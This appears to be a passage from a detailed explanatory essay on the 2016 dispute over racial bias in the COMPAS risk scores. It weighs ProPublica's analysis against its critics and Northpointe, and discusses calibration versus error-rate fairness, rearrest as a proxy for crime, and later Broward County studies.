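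Rudin and colleagues did not clear COMPAS either. They could not explain much of the score using criminal history, so it may rely heavily on questions about defendants' social and economic circumstances. Northpointe replied that the software counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link to criminal history became somewhat clearer. Northpointe also called the formula in its guide an informal description, and Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the real one may indeed be nonlinear in age. They credited ProPublica with making its data and code public, and said they could not have found the flaws in its analysis otherwise.

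### Two p-values just above 0.05

ProPublica's survival analysis used a Cox model of 10,314 defendants, including people with less than two years of records. The journalists added interaction terms between race and risk band to test whether the score worked differently by race.

White defendants rated high risk were rearrested at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants rated low risk, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. The ratios for medium versus low risk were 2.32 for white defendants and 1.95 for Black defendants. The p-values for these racial differences were 0.0574 for high risk and 0.0578 for medium risk, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05. ProPublica described the high-risk difference as "almost statistically significant". It then wrote that, because of the gap in the ratios, "we can conclude that the score is performing differently among racial subgroups."

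Flores and colleagues were right that this conclusion was too strong. Neither p-value meets the usual threshold, let alone the stricter one they recommended. The size of the difference is also uncertain. ProPublica's table implies that the Black high-to-low ratio was 0.83 times the white one, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.68 to 1.01, a range that includes both a substantial difference and none.

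The charge of "data torturing" is less fair. The critics made it because a p-value of 0.0578 is above the 0.05 threshold for significance, but ProPublica printed both p-values and acknowledged that this one was not significant. It also reported that the same test for violent reoffending found no significant difference, a result it would probably have left out if it were hiding inconvenient findings.

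The difference, even if real, does not show that COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants. Black defendants were rearrested at about 1.32 times the rate of white defendants in the low band and 1.09 times in the high band. The high-to-low ratio was smaller for Black defendants mainly because those rated low risk were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same rating, so if anything, the low rating understated their risk.

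In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that once it corrected for age, gender and prior crimes, Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. Larson cited a Cox model with these controls as confirmation of the original findings. This argument is more relevant than the two p-values because it concerns what happened to people after COMPAS scored them. If the result holds, a judge who already knows a defendant's record might need to interpret the same score differently for Black and white defendants. But the standard test for predictive bias does not hold criminal history constant, so this result would not contradict the critics' finding.

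ProPublica conceded one technical error to Northpointe. In the data for its violent-reoffending model, four of 10,985 defendants had overlapping time intervals. The journalists said that removing them would not change the results.

Flores and colleagues also complained that ProPublica had not stated the limitations of its study. In its methods paper, ProPublica reported its rate of matching errors and explained which cases it excluded, but it did not warn readers against generalizing from one county's pretrial defendants. Such a warning would have been useful because the article's headline was about software used across the country.

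### The testing standards and the criminologist

The critics wrote that ProPublica did not "appear to be aware" of the established standards for testing bias. They called this failure inexcusable and said the journalists had not done even a cursory literature review.

That last charge is wrong. The methods paper has a section on previous research that describes the federal study by Skeem and Lowenkamp and several others, including a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services program. Among 532 men in a work-release program, Whiteacre found that another risk tool had wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white people. He urged correctional facilities to check their tools with simple tables of correct and incorrect classifications, and ProPublica followed this approach in its error-rate analysis.

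ProPublica's analysis was much closer to the critics' test than the critics acknowledged. Its Cox model predicted rearrest from race, score and their interaction, which is essentially the slope-and-intercept test applied to the time until rearrest. The journalists also compared the score's accuracy by race and found it nearly identical, at 62.5 percent for white and 62.3 percent for Black defendants.

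But the journalists did not mention the *Standards* or explain why they preferred other measures, even though the federal study they cited had applied the standard test. They also did not define "bias." When abegong asked on GitHub whether ProPublica was claiming that COMPAS was statistically biased or unfair in some other sense, Larson told him to look more closely at the published articles.

The ethics charge rests partly on ProPublica's advice to its reporters, "when in doubt, ask". Flores and colleagues suggested that the journalists might have avoided their mistakes by asking "a criminologist". ProPublica had interviewed Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk assessment methods with Jay Singh, whose work the critics cited on how to split risk bands. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could not find a substantial set of US studies on whether risk scores were racially biased. "The data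 do not exist," she said. The methods paper does not say whether she or any other specialist checked the analysis before publication. A reviewer might well have caught the overstated conclusion from the Cox model, but a failure to have the analysis checked would not be evidence that the journalists acted unethically.

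## Two meanings of bias and how researchers judged the exchange

A given COMPAS score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants. But among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Both findings hold, and when rearrest rates differ as much as they did between these groups, the first finding makes a disparity like the second almost unavoidable.

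### The arithmetic behind the disagreement

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two findings with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, PPV is its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates. The equation follows from counting the correct and wrong flags in a group of N people. In that group, pN people are rearrested, and the score flags a share (1 − FNR) of those people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate.

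The counts that Flores and colleagues published, with medium and high scores flagged, give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 0.523 | 0.391 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.650 | 0.595 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 0.285 | 0.496 |
| p / (1 − p) | 1.097 | 0.642 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.540 | 0.681 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.715 | 0.504 |
| False positive rate (product of the last three rows) | 0.42 | 0.22 |

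The difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. If Black defendants had had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, their false positive rate would still have been 38 percent. Chouldechova calculated that to lower it to the white defendants' rate while keeping the predictive values equal, COMPAS would have had to classify about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were rearrested as low risk.

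Chouldechova found the gap across the range of cutoffs, not only at the two that ProPublica and the critics had tried, and also among defendants with few prior offenses. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants' odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times those of white defendants. Adjusting for age, gender, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. Chouldechova entered age in years, so ProPublica's use of three broad age groups cannot fully explain the difference that remains after adjustment, although a straight-line adjustment may still miss some of the effect of age. Like ProPublica's regression, Chouldechova's cannot show that the remaining difference is bias.

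Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with many levels. They set three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of rearrest in each group, people who are rearrested should have the same average score in each group, and people who are not rearrested should also have the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rearrest rates. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof covers any method of assigning risk, including a judge's estimate.

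COMPAS fails the two conditions on averages. Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated that among people who were not rearrested, the average score was 4.2 for Black defendants and 2.9 for white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, the averages were 6.2 and 4.7.

### Northpointe's case for equal meaning

Northpointe published a technical rebuttal in July 2016, arguing that error rates are of no practical use to someone assessing a defendant, because that person does not yet know who will reoffend. ProPublica calculated its false positive rate from defendants who did not reoffend, and a judge who sees a score of 8 cannot tell whether the defendant belongs to that group. Positive predictive value measures how likely a defendant labeled higher risk is to reoffend, which is what the judge needs to know, and by that measure COMPAS performed about equally well for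 the two races. The company attributed the unequal error rates to differences in base rates.

Flores and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Northpointe's using a different test. Northpointe compared rearrest rates above a cutoff, while Flores and colleagues tested whether scores across the full range predicted rearrest in the same way for each race. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a good reason to care about both tests. If the same score meant a different risk for each race, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently because of their race.

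Hamilton, who has a doctorate in criminology and teaches law at the University of Surrey, found Northpointe's defense self-serving and inconsistent. The company dismissed false positive and false negative rates as the wrong statistics, yet it promoted COMPAS's equal AUCs, which are calculated from those rates. In its 2017 guide for practitioners, it also cited similar error rates in a California county as evidence of fairness. These are fair criticisms of Northpointe's conduct, but they don't refute its point about what a judge needs to know.

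Hamilton also objected that Northpointe had called the predictive values equal without testing the differences, and found that the differences were statistically significant. But even if equal scores carried equal risks for both groups, the predictive value would be higher for Black defendants, because those flagged as higher risk tended to have higher scores. In the critics' counts, 46 percent of them had scores of 8 to 10, compared with 32 percent of the flagged white defendants.

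Hamilton's regression is more informative. Northpointe had described this standard test for predictive bias but had not reported running it. Flores and colleagues had run it with age and gender in the model, while Hamilton used only race and score. Both analyses used 5,278 defendants. Hamilton found that at the same score, Black defendants' odds of rearrest were 14 percent higher than white defendants', a difference significant at the 0.05 level. The slope relating score to rearrest did not differ by race.

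Hamilton concluded that COMPAS shows test bias in Black defendants' favor because it slightly understates their risk. This contradicts Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's claim that they found no bias in any instance, but it conflicts even more with the idea that COMPAS inflated Black defendants' scores.

### ProPublica's case for the wrongly flagged defendant

In its plain-language reply, ProPublica accepted that Black defendants' higher rearrest rate would lead to more of them being rated higher risk, but called this "not the whole story". It asked readers to consider the people COMPAS had wrongly flagged. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the journalists that a system could be unbiased from a sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor, connected the errors to due process, which exists to protect people from false accusations.

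Chouldechova quantified this concern. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, then among people who would not have been rearrested, the average extra penalty for Black defendants is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. For example, if a higher-risk rating meant 30 more days in jail, the critics' figures would imply about six extra days on average for Black defendants in this group. The calculation assumes that a high score leads to harsher treatment. If it led to help, such as job training, the same gap would mean that more Black defendants received it.

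ProPublica weakened its case by misdescribing its main statistic. It wrote that 45 percent of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23 percent of white defendants with comparable scores. Those figures are false positive rates, the share of defendants who did not reoffend that COMPAS had rated higher risk. Among all defendants rated higher risk, the group ProPublica described, 41 percent of white defendants and 37 percent of Black defendants were misclassified.

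The same confusion arose in Jeff Larson's August 2016 GitHub discussion with the data scientist Abe Gong. Larson wrote that COMPAS "over predicts" Black defendants' risk, and cited the 805 who were flagged but not rearrested. At the end of the same comment, he corrected a mistake in Gong's analysis, which had paired the violence score with data on general reoffending.

Gong replied that statistical bias means a systematic gap between predictions and outcomes, and that unequal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient to show it. Larson referred him to ProPublica's articles, but Gong said he had read them all more than once and they never defined "bias". The posted exchange ends with Gong asking ProPublica to state its meaning and saying he would accept a looser one.

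Gong was right about the word "over predicts", since Black defendants were rearrested at least as often as white defendants with similar scores. But "bias" isn't only a statistical term. Mayson, a law professor, distinguished two common uses in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). Some people call a procedure biased if it systematically overstates or understates one group's risk relative to another's. Others call it biased if its effects differ by race in a morally troubling way, even if it is equally accurate for everyone. Mayson judged that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right but emphasized different measures. ProPublica had moved toward this view later in 2016, when Angwin and Larson called such scores "simultaneously fair and unfair".

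### The case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long disagrees with this compromise, arguing in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that unequal false positive rates are not a form of unfairness.

In one of his examples, a teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, 2 of them wrong, and 20 Bs in the second, 4 of them wrong, so a B is correct 80 percent of the time in both. But the false positive rate, the share of A papers that get a B, is 10 percent in the first section (2 of 20) and 40 percent in the second (4 of 10).

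A student in the second section who wrongly received a B might complain that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks the student has a valid complaint about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section. The teacher used the same rubric for everyone, so his paper would not have received a better grade in the other section.

Long's second argument is about the remedy. To equalize false positive rates, courts would have to set a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, or a higher one for the other group. At some scores, judges would then detain white defendants and release Black defendants who were just as likely to be rearrested. If officials instead gave money to everyone above a certain score, Black defendants would need a higher score to get it under equal false positive rates. Long takes this as a sign that the measure does not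 track people's interests.

This is a strong argument against treating the error-rate gap as proof that COMPAS was unfair to individuals. It is weaker against Chouldechova's concern about how the burden of mistakes falls on groups. The sections of a course are arbitrary and students leave them at the end of the term, whereas wrongful detention can add to disadvantages that a Black defendant's family and neighbors already face. Long accepts that detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, and that this could justify different thresholds. But the justification would be the greater harm, and it would apply even if the false positive rates were equal.

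Long did not conclude that using COMPAS is fair. A calibrated score can still be needlessly inaccurate, and officials can set the threshold for detention too low. Chouldechova was more open to adjusting thresholds by race, and suggested that allowing somewhat unequal predictive values might sometimes be the best option.

### Rearrest as a measure of reoffending

Long's example also assumes that someone knows which papers deserve an A. In Broward County, nobody knew which defendants had reoffended, only which defendants police had arrested again. In 2017, according to FBI figures cited by Mayson, police departments cleared 45.6 percent of reported violent offenses and 17.6 percent of reported property offenses by arrest.

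Using rearrest to measure reoffending can distort racial comparisons if police catch offenders of one race more often. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who reoffend. If police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and three-quarters in the second, the rearrest rates are 20 and 30 percent. A score that accurately predicted rearrest for both groups would rate the second as riskier, and the critics' regressions would show no predictive bias, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

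ProPublica's measure has the same problem. Its false positives include anyone who was flagged and committed another crime but was not caught. Chouldechova warned that if the chance of being caught differs by race, fairness tests on such data may mislead, whichever measure they use.

Mayson wrote that racial gaps in arrest data may arise because police enforce the law unequally or because rates of offending differ. There is good evidence of unequal enforcement for some crimes. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. The cause is less clear for other crimes. In 2017, the Black arrest rate for murder and robbery was about seven times the white rate, but arrest figures alone cannot show how much of that difference comes from policing.

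The Broward data can't separate the two explanations either. The critics' result for violent rearrest is somewhat reassuring, because police have less discretion over violent crime and Black defendants were still no less likely to be rearrested for it than white defendants with the same score. But the general COMPAS scale predicts any new arrest, including for minor crimes, where police have the most discretion. Calibration to that outcome, though good evidence about future arrests, is therefore much weaker evidence about future crime.

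Mayson did not think that equalizing error rates would solve this, because nobody can tell how large a correction to make without knowing the true rates of offending. She also did not favor returning to unaided judgment, since judges rely on the same racially unequal past, only less visibly. She argued that officials should not use data that fail to represent serious crime, or substitute "any arrest" for serious crime because it is easier to measure. Where the data are reliable, she wanted officials to respond to high risk with support instead of detention whenever possible.

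Adjusting predictions can also cause great harm. Mayson described a study in which Richard Berk altered juvenile records so that an algorithm would predict violent rearrest equally often for Black and white youths. The algorithm then missed 98 percent of the violent rearrests of Black youths and 92 percent of those of white youths. Mayson argued that Black victims would suffer more of the harm because most violence occurs within racial groups.

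### How researchers received the critique

The harshest later verdict on ProPublica came partly from the same critics. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues wrote *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018) in response to a study that had found untrained people nearly as accurate as COMPAS. In passing, they said that several articles had "taken to task" the ProPublica journalists for failing to understand base rates, percentages and statistical significance.

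Flores and Lowenkamp were among the rejoinder's eight authors, as were Edward Latessa and Ralph Serin, whom the 2016 article had thanked for their comments. Four of the eight, including Lowenkamp, worked at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, whose journal, *Federal Probation*, published the rejoinder. The group stated that none of them had ties to Northpointe, but their judgment isn't independent of the original critique.

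Holsinger and colleagues also offered weak evidence. They cited three works, one of which was the critics' own article. Another was a paper by Chouldechova, who treats the error rates as real and shows how they could lead to harsher penalties for Black defendants. She does not accuse ProPublica of misunderstanding statistics.

Chouldechova credited Flores and colleagues with verifying that COMPAS is well calibrated, and other researchers outside their circle have cited them for much the same finding. Mayson called their work an independent study that found COMPAS equally predictive for both races. Long quoted their conclusion that a score means roughly the same chance of recidivism regardless of race, but mistakenly attributed it to the makers of COMPAS. These citations show that the finding spread beyond criminology, but not that researchers accepted the charges of incompetence or unethical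 conduct, or that the article changed criminologists' minds.

Northpointe used the article more broadly. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* links to it below the company's own report and says it "refutes" ProPublica's claims of racial bias. Flores and colleagues had written that they were not advocating for COMPAS, and their tables reproduce the gap in error rates.

Hamilton's assessment was more independent and focused on ProPublica and Northpointe. She faulted both for choosing the measures that suited them, and was harder on Northpointe because it had a product to protect. She rejected the company's suggestion that error rates are improper statistics, noting that researchers widely accept them. She found that COMPAS slightly favored Black defendants on the standard test but appeared to overpredict their risk on several other measures.

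That verdict gives the other measures too much weight. Most of them, including the differences in average scores, also follow from unequal base rates and add no independent evidence. Hamilton also reported that COMPAS was poorly calibrated because it flagged 58 percent of Black defendants when 52 percent were rearrested. But calibration compares people with the same score, whereas her comparison, like ProPublica's similar one, depends on the cutoff.

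Some researchers have questioned the data more than either side's interpretation of them. In the 2021 paper *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues warned that computer scientists often use ProPublica's data to show that their algorithms perform well, but don't account for the complexities of criminal justice. Sarah Desmarais, the risk assessment researcher whom ProPublica had interviewed in 2016, co-wrote the paper.

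### Later evidence from Broward County

Both sides had compared only Black and white defendants. Hamilton used the same data in *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) to compare Hispanic defendants with others. According to Mayson, the paper found even larger disparities between Hispanic and white defendants than ProPublica had found between Black and white defendants. The critics' finding of similar predictions for Black and white defendants therefore can't be assumed to hold for other groups.

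The 2016 dispute also left open how the scores affected people, since neither side measured their effect on judges' decisions. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a 2024 study of confinement in Broward County, Bahl, Topaz and several colleagues concluded that the overall incarceration rate fell but that differences in COMPAS scores widened the racial gap in confinement. These findings are consistent with both Flores and colleagues' hope that risk scores would help reduce incarceration and ProPublica's fear that they would deepen racial disparities.
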